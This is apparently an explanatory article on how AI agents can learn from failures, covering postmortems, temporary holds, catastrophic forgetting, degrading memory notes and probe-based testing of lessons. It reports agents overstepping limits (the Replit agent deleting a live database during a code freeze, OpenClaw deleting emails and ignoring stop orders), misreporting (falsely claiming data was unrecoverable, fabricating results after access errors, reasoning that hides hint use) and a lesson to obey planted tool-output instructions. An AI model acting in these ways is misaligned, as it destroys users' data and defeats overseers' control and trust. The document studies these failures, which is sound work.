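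Interviews carry over less well to AI agents. Accident investigators ask crew members why they acted, then compare the answers with recordings and physical evidence. A model can give a plausible explanation that leaves out what influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned this only 25% of the time on average. Newer models may do better, but a log of the agent's inputs and actions is still stronger evidence than its explanation. People's explanations can also be wrong. Four of Baron and Hershey's students denied taking the outcome into account, though all four had.

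Blameless language is less important for agents than for people. Google uses it largely because people who fear punishment may hide problems, whereas a harness can log every tool call without the agent's cooperation. The related habit of looking for faults in the system is still useful. If Ellery accepts a time without a zone and silently assumes UTC, changing it to reject such times would protect every agent that uses it.

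### One team's experience with a rule after every error

*It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) describes a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that wrote new rules whenever its AI agents made mistakes. About a dozen specialized agents loaded the shared rules at the start of each session. After five months, AI models searched about 4,000 recorded conversations and found roughly 1,900 failures that someone or something had caught.

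A missing rule caused only 0.6% of failures in one set of conversations and 2.8% in the other. In about 79%, the relevant rule was already in the agent's context, but the agent didn't recognize that it applied. In another 12 to 13%, the agent recognized the rule and broke it anyway. Another written rule would probably have added little in most of these cases.

This is an uncontrolled account of one business, and AI models labeled the failures. The evidence quoted for the labels fully supported only 44% of them, although a second review also found that missing rules were rare. They may be rare partly because the team writes a rule after every error, and so soon has a rule for most errors. The count also leaves out failures that a rule prevented.

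The team's most striking figure had this last problem. In 19 cases where agents had repeated work that was already settled, a person caught 14, automatic checks caught 5 and written rules caught none. The team later noted in a correction that it had found these cases by searching for a person's complaints, so the search could not have found any that a written rule had prevented.

A smaller, controlled part of the project suggests that rules do help. The team replayed moments from real failures with and without the relevant rule. The most capable model repeated the failure in 9% of replays without the rule and 3% with it, though there were few replays.

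The business now relies more on automatic checks that run when an agent calls a tool. These are closer to the stronger remedies in *RCA²*, but only about one in eight alerts from its check on new documents identifies a real problem. The team advises others to review their last twenty failures before writing another rule. If the agent already had the right rule in most of those cases, the team's advice is to work on getting the agent to apply it at the right moment.

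## When one failure is enough to act on

An agent that always waits for a second failure will do some kinds of harm twice. If a task comes up once a quarter, the second failure may be months away. If many copies of the agent do the same work, several may make the same mistake before any one of them makes it twice. Nakayashiki's experiments can't measure the harm from waiting, because they included only chance failures.

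An agent can act right after a failure without being certain what caused it. A precaution can be worth adopting even if it is probably unnecessary, as long as its downsides are small and the harm it could prevent is serious enough.

### How likely a lesson has to be

Let p be the probability that a lesson is true, B the benefit of adopting it if it is true, and C the cost of adopting it if it is false. Adopting the lesson gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. On average, this is better than changing nothing when

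pB > (1 − p)C

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)B gives the threshold:

p / (1 − p) > C / B

The left side is the odds that the lesson is true. If acting on a false lesson does a hundredth of the harm that acting on a true one prevents, odds of 1 to 100 are enough to act on.

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file and considers the lesson "ask a person before any deletion that can't be undone". Each confirmation takes one minute, and the agent makes 100 such deletions a year. The lesson counts as true if, without it, the agent would delete the company's live database within the year. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a case in which a rental-software company was down for 30 hours, so this example uses a loss of 1,800 minutes. The confirmations take 100 minutes whether or not the lesson is true, so B is 1,800 − 100 = 1,700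 and C is 100. C/B is about 0.06, and the agent should adopt the lesson if p is above 5.6%.

This calculation leaves out the lost data and treats a minute of outage as no worse than a minute of one person's time, so the real threshold is probably lower. However, a person who gets many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading, and then the confirmations prevent fewer mistakes. Replit, a platform for building apps with AI, makes it harder to approve a database restore without reading by requiring people to read a warning and type "restore" before they can continue.

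The agent should not, however, abandon Ellery after a single 503. In the earlier illustration, Zanric fails on 39.6% of nights, a healthy Ellery on 15.8% and a broken one on 90%. Switching to Zanric therefore saves 0.504 manual re-runs a night if Ellery is broken and adds 0.238 if it is healthy. That makes C/B 0.47, so switching is worthwhile only if the odds of a breakdown are above 0.47. After one failure, they are only about 0.12.

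Those figures assume that a broken Ellery stays broken. If the provider repairs it within a week, a permanent switch saves three or four re-runs during the outage and then adds about 85 over the rest of the year. That makes B negative, so the permanent rule is a mistake even if the agent was right that Ellery had broken.

The formula also compares adopting a lesson now with never adopting it. But the agent can often wait for one more run, in which case acting now only prevents the harm that run could do. With Ellery, waiting another night adds about half a re-run if the tool is broken, whereas the next mistaken deletion could take the company offline.

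### Failures that teach at once

A single failure can justify a lesson when it leaves little doubt about what will happen next time, or when a repeat would be so harmful that even a small chance of it matters.

| Kind of failure | Example | What one instance supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic error | A tool rejects an empty file name | The same call will fail again | Whether similar tools have the same rule |
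| Explicit message | A function no longer exists, or the agent lacks permission | Repeating the call is pointless for now | Whether someone will restore access |
| Correction by a user | "Don't delete any email until I approve it" | What this user wants for this task | What the user wants elsewhere |
| Severe or irreversible harm | The agent deletes live data | The agent is able to do this | Why it happened and how likely it is to recur |

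Error messages help separate chance failures from lasting ones. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes errors that call for a retry, such as a 503, from those that call for a corrected request or for stopping. A 403 error for a missing access token calls for stopping, because another attempt can't supply the token. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses a test suite designed so that retries always fail after a "permission denied" or "not found" error but succeed half the time after a timeout or a locked database.

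Real error messages can be less clear. Woo and colleagues treat a missing file as ambiguous, since the agent may have the wrong path or need to report the problem. They wrote rules to classify errors by their wording and tested them on an unseen benchmark. The rules led to correct guidance for 29.8% of the explicit errors, wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest.

Models often respond to these errors wrongly. After a temporary error, five of six open models tested by Woo and colleagues repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. In a separate test, a coding agent tried to fetch data from a service that refused it access. With Qwen3-8B, the agent made an average of 7.7 requests and wrote a results file with made-up data in 33% of runs. With Qwen3-32B, it averaged 3.8 requests and made up data in 50% of runs. When the researchers' software added a note that retrying wouldn't help and that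 the agent should tell the user, the agent made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. The sample was small, with six tasks per model.

A larger comparison also found that permanent faults cause more trouble than temporary ones. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, with a prompt warning that tools might fail. On average, the models recovered from 81% of explicit temporary faults but only 38% of explicit permanent ones. Part of the gap exists because permanent faults are harder to handle. A retry is enough for a temporary fault, while a permanent one requires finding another route or recognizing that none exists.

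An agent should act on a user's correction the first time, because the user is the authority on what they want. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent began deleting emails without her approval and ignored two orders to stop. It later saved her request as a permanent rule. Saving it was reasonable, but the rule should cover only her email, or the agent would need her approval to do anything.

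### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, which prohibited any changes, but the agent deleted the live database. According to Lemkin's company, SaaStr, the losses included 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. This was false, and Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

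This single incident showed that an agent in a development session could delete live data, as Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed. Development and production shared a database, so any later session with the same access could have done the same. Written instructions were not enough to protect the data. SaaStr says it had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze.

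The incident doesn't show why the agent ran the command. When questioned, the agent said it had panicked after seeing empty query results, but a model's own explanation is weak evidence of the cause. It is also unclear why the agent gave false information about recovery. SaaStr calls this deception, but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A single case also doesn't show how often such deletions happen or support a rule that agents should never work with databases.

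Replit acted before it had answers to these questions. CPO Magazine reports that the company began separating development and production databases while it was still starting its postmortem. This was sensible because separation helps whether the agent misread its instructions, ignored them or mistook live data for test data. According to Replit's documentation, agent sessions now connect to a development database.

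Separating the databases protects live data but doesn't stop an agent from changing code during a freeze, and SaaStr says that enforcing a true freeze remains a problem on all such platforms. Separation also fails if the agent's credentials work on both sides. In the PocketOS case, nine months later, TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes access tokens that let an agent in a test environment reach production. One call then deleted the live data and its backups without any confirmation. A company that had learned only to use two databases from Replit's incident could still have lost its data this way.

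### Holding off without learning a rule

Often an agent should change its behaviour right after a failure, even though it has too little evidence for a lasting lesson. It can then use a temporary hold, a reversible restriction that expires unless new evidence justifies renewing it.

The HTTP standard already provides for this. The text reproduced by Parlov describes a 503 error as a temporary overload or scheduled maintenance that will probably clear after a delay. The server can include a "Retry-After" field with a suggested wait. If Ellery's server sends a value of one hour, the agent can wait that long and then try again, without saving any opinion about Ellery's reliability.

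Suppose Ellery fails on two nights in a row, which is enough in the earlier illustration to justify using Zanric. The agent could write, "Use Zanric for the next two nights, then try Ellery once. Reason: 503 errors on 3 and 4 March." Unlike a permanent switch, this instruction includes a later trial of Ellery. If Ellery was healthy all along, the two nights with Zanric add about half a re-run. If Ellery is still broken after that, the trial requires about half a re-run more than another night with Zanric would, and the agent can renew the instruction.

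An agent can be right to pause after a single failure if repeating the action might do damage. Woo and colleagues warn that a timeout doesn't prove that an operation failed. If a payment request times out, the payment may have gone through, and a retry could charge the customer twice. The agent should stop until it has checked the account, but it doesn't need a lasting rule against that payment service.

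After severe harm, a temporary hold can be much broader than any lesson the evidence would support. For example, the harness could block all deletions until a person has reviewed the incident. That would be too restrictive as a permanent rule, but it may be justified for a day or two.

A hold also has to work even if the agent ignores or forgets it. Lemkin's code freeze was a temporary hold, but it existed only as instructions to the agent, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce it. Yue's order not to act was also part of a conversation, and commenters cited by Tom's Hardware believed the agent lost it when its software compressed the early messages to make room for a large inbox. Code that rejects the forbidden calls would have worked in both cases.

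### Evidence that agents learn too little

Agents repeat mistakes they have had a chance to learn from. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed an agent through 500 financial calculation tasks while it added lessons to its memory. The agent failed 142 tasks, judged against reference answers. Of these, 115 (81%) were related to at least one later failure, and 73 to five or more.

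Two failures count as "related" here if their descriptions and diagnoses scored above 0.8 on a measure of text similarity. Errors with different causes can also score that high, especially when all the tasks are financial calculations. There was also no matching run without lessons, so the count doesn't show how many errors the lessons prevented.

Adding more lessons may not help either. In another test by Nguyen and colleagues, an agent could add lessons but never edit or delete them. Its accuracy peaked at 57% after 150 training steps and fell to 7% after 1,000. By then, the agent had 919 entries and most of its outputs contained no usable answer.

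In *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, Gumaan (October 2026) gave eight small models positions from Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello, along with a record of a move that had just failed because it was illegal or clearly losing. On a fixed set of moves that the models were mostly unlikely to choose, the failed move was their top choice in 12% of cases before they saw the record and 23% afterwards. For moves the models already favoured, the rate fell from 91% to 38%.

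Gumaan's explanation is that writing a move into the transcript pulls its probability towards a middling level, however likely it was before. This makes a bad move more likely if the model would never otherwise have made it, and only partly suppresses one it was about to make. Telling three of the models not to repeat failed moves made no difference. All eight models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

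In *Memory Isn't Learning* (2026), the engineer Christopher Meiklejohn describes similar trouble with Claude, a much more capable model. Claude wrote a background job that was supposed to mark concerts as live when they started, but the job misread the database's date format and did nothing. After a fix, Claude copied the faulty pattern into a second job and removed the fix from the first. The next repair left old code in one of the two jobs, which broke it again. Claude also saved a note not to push changes directly to the main codebase but, according to Meiklejohn, broke that rule in the same session.

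Meiklejohn's account shows that a lesson can be correct, saved and still ineffective. Meiklejohn also concludes that the memory system prevented no mistakes, but one person's account can't establish that, since prevented mistakes go unnoticed. Meiklejohn eventually added tests that run both jobs against a real database, which can catch the date error even if Claude ignores its notes.

A wrong formula, an illegal move and a misread date are all faults that will cause the same failure again under the same conditions. None of these three sources tests what an agent should learn when a sound decision fails by chance, so they don't support writing a rule after a single 503 error. They also can't show how often agents miss true lessons in general, because that requires tests that mix chance failures with ones that reveal a real fault. In several of these cases the agent already had a relevant lesson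 or had just seen the failure, so saving lessons more readily would not have been enough to prevent the repeat.

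## Choosing where to store the lesson without damaging what works

Storing a lesson can damage things an agent already does well, even if the lesson is true. Training it into the weights can disturb abilities unrelated to the failure, and adding it to notes that a model keeps rewriting can corrupt the older notes.

### Why training on one case changes others

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that include a 1. Once it answered all of them correctly, they trained it on the 17 that include a 2. After a single round of training on the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. This loss of old abilities during training on new material is called catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting.

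It happens because different tasks share the same weights. Suppose a tiny model calculates a score for switching from Ellery to Zanric:

score = a × (1 if the task is an export) + b × (1 if Ellery just returned a 503)

Both weights, a and b, start at 0. A developer trains the model on one export after a 503, with a target score of 1. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, and both inputs are 1, so a step that removes the error sets both a and b to 0.5. The model now scores 1 after a 503, as intended, but its score on an ordinary night has also risen from 0 to 0.5, although the lesson had nothing to do with ordinary nights.

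Setting a to 0 and b to 1 would have fitted the same lesson with no side effect, but you can't tell from a single example which solution is right. In a model like this one, the more an old case's inputs overlap with the new case's, the larger the side effect on the old case. A large network has far more weights, but many of them serve several tasks, so the same problem arises.

### Replay, penalties and two speeds of learning

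The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. If the developer adds an ordinary night with a target score of 0, a = 0 and b = 1 are the only values that fit both cases.

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, doesn't need the old examples during new training. It penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most before:

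loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fₖ (θₖ − θₖ,old)²

θₖ is a weight, θₖ,old is its value before the new training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fₖ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's old outputs depended on that weight. In the export example, scores on ordinary nights depended on a but not on b, so the penalty protects a and lets the new training store the lesson in b.

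In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain solves this problem with two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores individual episodes, while the neocortex learns slowly from many episodes mixed together. They illustrated this with a network that had been trained on birds and fish and then had to learn about penguins, which are birds that swim but can't fly. Training on penguins alone was fast but damaged what the network had learned about other animals. Mixing penguins in with the other animals was slower but did little damage. An agent can copy this arrangement by saving each run's record immediately and generalizing later.

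Replay still works in current language models, and a model can write the old examples itself. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 4 billion parameters learned to judge the stance of Chinese texts. Training on that task alone lowered its accuracy on four other tasks by 4.3 points on average. When the researchers mixed in questions and answers the model had generated beforehand, accuracy on those tasks rose by 1.1 points, and the model learned the new task about as well. The generated examples covered four subjects, and none came from the test tasks. Replaying examples from only one subject barely helped.

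If the total number of examples is fixed, adding replay leaves fewer examples of the new task. When Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical questions with replay, the worst loss on an old task shrank from 1.56 points to 0.68, but the gain on medical questions also fell, from 1.17 points to 0.49. A lower learning rate can sometimes improve results on the new task and also preserve old abilities. For a smaller model, the lowest rate they tested improved performance on the new task by 12 points and preserved 97% of the answers that had been correct on old tasks. The highest rate made the model worse at the new task and preserved only 33%.

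Average scores can hide this kind of damage. In another of their tests, accuracy on old tasks changed by only 0.05 points, but the model began getting 3.56% of the questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, while another 3.61% went from wrong to right. To find out whether a lesson did harm, a developer should compare individual answers before and after training.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

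The training method also affects how well a model keeps its old abilities. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy supplied answers, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two on a 3-billion-parameter language model that learned mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and on a robot model that learned to pick up a can. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning had left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had reduced them considerably.

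Their explanation uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old model's. Suppose that after a temporary error, a model retries immediately 80% of the time, checks the service's status 15% of the time and switches tools 5% of the time. Only checking and switching work. A developer could raise the model's success rate to 90% in many ways, including these two:

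| | Retry | Check status | Switch tools | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 15% | 5% | – |
| Strengthen both working responses equally | 10% | 67.5% | 22.5% | 1.36 |
| Copy examples that nearly always switch | 10% | 1% | 89% | 1.93 |

Reinforcement learning tends to change the model less because it builds on answers the model already produces. Fine-tuning can change it much more, depending on the examples. In a small image-recognition test, the divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in the language models it explained 71%. When Shenfeld and colleagues designed fine-tuning examples to keep the divergence as small as possible, fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. How much a model forgets therefore depends on how close the target answers are to its existing behaviour.

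*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) applies this reasoning to self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. If the copy favours a different mix of successful answers, the divergence grows even though the success rate is the same. The paper predicts that this causes more forgetting, assuming that the relationship Shenfeld and colleagues found also holds in self-distillation.

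Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute that relationship in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts, and found that reinforcement learning also caused catastrophic forgetting. They argue that forgetting depends on how far the model's behaviour moves on old tasks, and that measuring the movement on the new task is a good substitute only if the tasks are similar. Their method protects the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, which avoids the computation that Fisher information requires, and they report that it consistently reduced forgetting.

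Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether models kept general skills, using established benchmarks, while Luo and colleagues tested whether models kept tasks they had learned shortly before. An agent that trains on one lesson after another also needs to keep what it learned recently, so it can't rely on reinforcement learning alone to protect its earlier lessons.

### How one new text spreads

Training can also make a model apply new information where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After training on an invented text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Seeing a text three times, with other training in between, was enough to produce this pattern.

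The effect was strongest when the key word was unexpected. The word tended to spread to other answers if the model had given it a probability below about one in a thousand in that sentence, and it spread very little above that level. This matters for lessons from failures because the most memorable failures are often surprising. The relationship between a word's probability and its spread was much weaker when the researchers put the same texts in the prompt instead of training the model on them.

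Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce the spread. One was to rewrite the text with intermediate explanations that made the surprising word more predictable, which reduced the spread by a median of 50 to 75%, depending on the model. The other was to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes. In PaLM 2, this reduced the spread by a median of 96%, and the model still learned the text. The researchers couldn't explain why discarding the largest changes worked.

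The effects of updates can also add up. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material from a passage and then trains on it. SEAL correctly answered 47.0% of questions about a passage it could no longer see, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined over eight successive updates, though it didn't collapse. SEAL had no protection against forgetting. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that can reject or scale down an update before the model keeps it.

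### When rewriting damages the notes

Text notes avoid these problems because they don't change the model's weights. But many memory systems have a model rewrite its notes after every few tasks, which can also do damage.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tests this with puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The researchers picked 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model then updated its notes after each puzzle, with access to the correct solution. After ten rounds, it solved 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it solved nearly all of them.

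The gap was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. Accuracy averaged 55.8% with notes updated after each puzzle and 70.0% with notes written in one go. Some of the drop from 100% probably comes from how they chose the puzzles, because a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it on another try. A larger test with 33 puzzles gives a fairer baseline. Over ten runs, the model averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten rounds.

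More capable agents didn't avoid the decline. The researchers gave four models a coding agent that could freely inspect, revise and delete its own notes, and tested each on 50 puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The peak scores somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers picked the best of several checkpoints and each puzzle is worth two points. Claude Sonnet 5 also finished above its score without memory, so its notes still helped at the end, though less than before.

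The paper identifies three ways the notes go wrong. First, models combine experiences that don't belong together. One entry on the project's website was meant for puzzles about objects inside a frame but included steps from two other types of puzzle. Second, models make lessons too general. For tasks about changing a substance's state, one note recommended a lighter, fire or an oven, although many of those tasks require cooling or freezing. Third, if all the recent tasks are alike, the notes fit them too closely. The agent still solved exact repeats but failed on small variations.

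Repeated rewrites can also remove the detail that made a note usable. One early note was about finding the maximum size. By round 50, it described only the maximum of a "derived per-object numeric attribute", so a reader could no longer tell what to measure.

### What causes the damage

To find which part of the process was responsible, the researchers limited how GPT-5.4 could update its notes after each puzzle.

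| How the agent kept its experience | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes only, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but never rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add notes only, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw solutions and write no notes | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting the most damaging step, but in this table, hiding the old notes made a bigger difference than forbidding rewriting. Apparently, mistakes in early notes influenced the later ones. Hiding the old notes isn't practical, however. When the agent processed eight puzzles at a time, hiding the notes lowered accuracy slightly, and the agent wrote nearly five times as many entries because it couldn't see which ones it already had.

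The agent ended at 59.0% when it rewrote its notes after every 32 puzzles, compared with 43.2% when it had to rewrite them after every puzzle. A larger batch makes it easier to see which experiences belong together.

Raw records often worked better than any notes. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 51.6% of ALFWorld's household tasks without memory, 75.3% with notes from Agentic Context Engineering, the best of three note-writing methods, and 91.1% with records of past runs in its prompt. But on AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with notes from the same method and at most 70% with raw records. Prompt length explains little of the decline, since padding prompts to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points.

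This damage differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network forgets old tasks when it trains on new ones. These notes got worse while the tasks stayed the same. Mixing different tasks protects a network, but it made the notes worse because the model merged unrelated lessons. Rewriting can also add false statements, which the agent may follow with confidence, whereas forgetting removes knowledge. The distinction isn't perfect, since the vermilion effect added false statements to the weights.

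Replay won't help if the model merges the replayed examples into the same faulty rule, so the model needs access to the original records. Automatic prompt tuning raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%, recovering some of the loss. The tuned prompt includes an instruction to treat a stored strategy "only as a tentative hint, not a correct rule".

### Using a lesson once and discarding it

An agent can also write a lesson for the task at hand and discard it afterwards. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) built a system that keeps only the records and outcomes of past runs. Before a new task, it either shows the agent similar records or uses them to write temporary advice. It chooses between the two based on what worked on similar tasks.

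Across three benchmarks and three models, the system succeeded in 59.9% of tasks on average. Agents with only raw records succeeded in 53.5%, those with only stored lessons in 49.0%, and those with both in 49.3%. Agents without memory averaged about 41%, so even stored lessons helped overall, despite the paper's title.

The system differs from the others in more than what it stores, but Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of discarding the advice by testing a version that kept it for later tasks. Keeping the advice lowered success in all four settings they tried, by amounts ranging from 3 points for the stronger model on ALFWorld to 28 points for the weaker one.

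A false lesson can lead the agent to act wrongly. The record of that run then contains the wrong action, and a model that later reads the record may draw the same false lesson again. If so, deleting or discarding the original lesson doesn't fully prevent the cycle, because its effects remain in the records. The evidence for this is only suggestive. Lessons written from runs that had used harmful-looking lessons were more likely to look harmful themselves, but harder tasks could produce the same pattern.

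### Choosing the place

These results suggest that the agent should save the raw record first, wait before writing a general rule, and store any lesson in the most local and reversible place that the evidence supports.

| Place | Evidence needed | Example | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw record | The failure happened | "4 March: Ellery returned a 503" | Usually unnecessary, as it makes no claim about the cause |
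| Current session or temporary hold | Enough suspicion to justify a small precaution | Use Zanric for two nights | Let it expire |
| Memory store | A tested correction with a clear scope | End the sales export at midnight New York time | Delete the note |
| Harness | Success in the range of jobs the rule will affect | Reject any time sent to Ellery without a time zone | Restore the old code |
| Weights | Many varied cases, and checks on old abilities | A general habit of checking time zones | Restore an older version of the model |

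The last step, training the lesson into the model's weights, is the hardest to reverse. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers can revise or delete individual text entries, but a lesson spread across the weights is hard to locate, date or remove. Restoring an older model also erases everything else the agent has learned since. However, the agent can use a lesson in its weights without having to find and read a note, and the training may help in new situations. Weights are best suited to stable skills that the agent uses often.

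A place further down the table can still be the safer choice if the rule is narrow. As the calligraphy business found, agents often fail to follow rules they have already been given. If tests show that Ellery misreads all times that lack a time zone, a check on that one tool could be more reliable than a note and almost as easy to remove.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Raw records pile up, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that newer entries can make an old one useless by crowding it out of the search results. An agent that keeps only the record of the missing sales might not retrieve it when exporting refunds. Once records from several jobs point to the same cause, the agent should write the general rule. It should work from the original records in one batch, rather than from its earlier notes, and keep a link to each record so that it can recheck the rule if a later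 run contradicts it.

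## Testing a lesson before keeping it and removing it later

The easiest way to test a lesson is to give it to the agent and retry the failed task, but a single success is very weak evidence that the lesson helped. An agent that normally succeeds at a task 60% of the time will also succeed 60% of the time after reading a useless lesson. If a good lesson raises the rate to 75%, a successful retry is only 1.25 times as likely with it as with the useless one.

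Agents' results vary even when nothing changes. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), Lee, Choi and colleagues reran an agent without memory on tasks it usually solved without memory, and it failed 9.7% of the time. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models did better on a second attempt, but a plain request to retry worked about as well as two of the prompts that guided the model's reflection. A fair test of a lesson therefore has to compare retries that use it with retries that don't.

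### How many runs a test needs

If p₁ is the success rate without the lesson and p₂ the rate with it, each group needs roughly this many runs:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Success without the lesson | Success with it | Runs in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | about 1,470 |
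| 60% | 75% | about 150 |
| 60% | 90% | about 30 |

Running 300 exports to check one note is impractical, but faults that always cause a failure need far fewer runs. For the missing evening sales, 20 replays were enough to confirm the corrected time window. Starting both groups from the same saved state, with the same random tool failures, also reduces the number of runs needed.

But replays of one night's job can't show whether the lesson would do harm elsewhere.

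### Trying to break the lesson first

Tang and colleagues, whose format for writing lessons appeared earlier, designed a test for this called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution. It treats a lesson as a hypothesis and looks for cases that would refute it:

1. After a run, a model proposes up to three lessons in that format.
2. For each lesson, the system assembles 40 test tasks, or probes. Eight target probes are tasks that the lesson should help with. Sixteen falsification probes are tasks where it might do harm, such as cases at the edge of its precondition or look-alikes that need a different action. Sixteen regression probes are tasks that the agent already solves.
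3. The agent attempts the probes with and without the lesson, which stays out of permanent memory.
4. The system calculates three statistics from the verifier's scores, then commits, refines or rejects the lesson.

For the time-zone lesson, the refunds export would be a good target probe. The web-traffic export, which counts days in UTC, would be a falsification probe, and an export that already sends a time zone would be a regression probe.

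The three statistics and their default limits are:

- Gain is the average change in score on the target probes, and must be at least 3 percentage points.
- The falsification rate is the share of falsification probes on which the score drops or the expected effect doesn't appear. It can be at most 5%.
- Regression damage is the average drop on the regression probes, with improvements counted as zero. It can be at most 1 point.

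A lesson that meets all three limits enters memory. If it has enough gain but breaks another limit, the system checks whether a narrower precondition would separate the failures from the successes. If so, it narrows the precondition once and tests the lesson again on new probes. It rejects everything else. Tang and colleagues give an example of each outcome:

| Lesson | Gain | Falsification failures | Regression damage | Decision |
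|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a round-trip flight with all details given, select round-trip mode and fill in both dates before searching | Above the limit | 0 of 16 | 0.6% | Commit |
| For any request to "reschedule", edit the existing event | 10.4% | 3 of 16 | 2.7% | Refine |
| The same, but only if exactly one event matches and the user wants a new time for it | 7.6% | 0 of 16 | 0.8% | Commit |
| If a tool's output contains an urgent instruction, follow it without checking the user's request | Positive | 5 of 16 | 4.9% | Reject |

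The last lesson sped up some tasks, but it would also have made the agent obey instructions planted by an attacker. No narrower precondition separated the harmful cases from the others.

In one run, the system kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had enough gain but failed 22.8% of their falsification probes on average. A test based only on improvement would have kept those 101 too.

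Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. They counted a kept lesson as harmful if it made the agent worse on separate evaluation tasks, and recorded a violation when a stored lesson didn't have its expected effect later.

| Version | Harmful lessons among those kept | Later violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| No monitoring after storage | 6.5% | 10.6% |
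| No regression probes | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| A language model's judgement in place of verifiers | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| No falsification probes | 10.6% | 9.4% |

This table is better evidence for the method than the paper's main comparison, where the system gets its best scores with DeepSeek-V3.1 while many of the competing agents use GPT-4 or GPT-4o. When both used GPT-4o, the system beat the best alternative on WebArena by 2.5 points (39.2% to 36.7%).

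### What sixteen probes can show

With 16 falsification probes, one failure is a rate of 6.25%, which is already above the 5% limit. In practice, the rule is that a lesson must pass all 16. (The kept lessons in the run above had an average failure rate of 1.3%, which doesn't fit this rule, so that run may have used more probes.)

Passing all 16 probes is still weak evidence that the true failure rate is below 5%. If a lesson does harm in a share r of such cases, it passes every probe with probability (1 − r)¹⁶. That probability is 44% when r is 5%, 19% when r is 10%, and 5% when r is about 17%. So after 16 passes, we can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 17%. To lower that bound to 5%, a lesson would have to pass 59 probes in a row.

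These percentages describe tasks like the probes, which the system picks because they look risky, so the lesson may do harm less often on ordinary tasks. But if the system never picks a certain kind of case, more probes of the usual kinds won't reveal harm in those cases. The paper's mathematical guarantee requires confidence bounds like these, but the rule in its experiments uses the raw rates.

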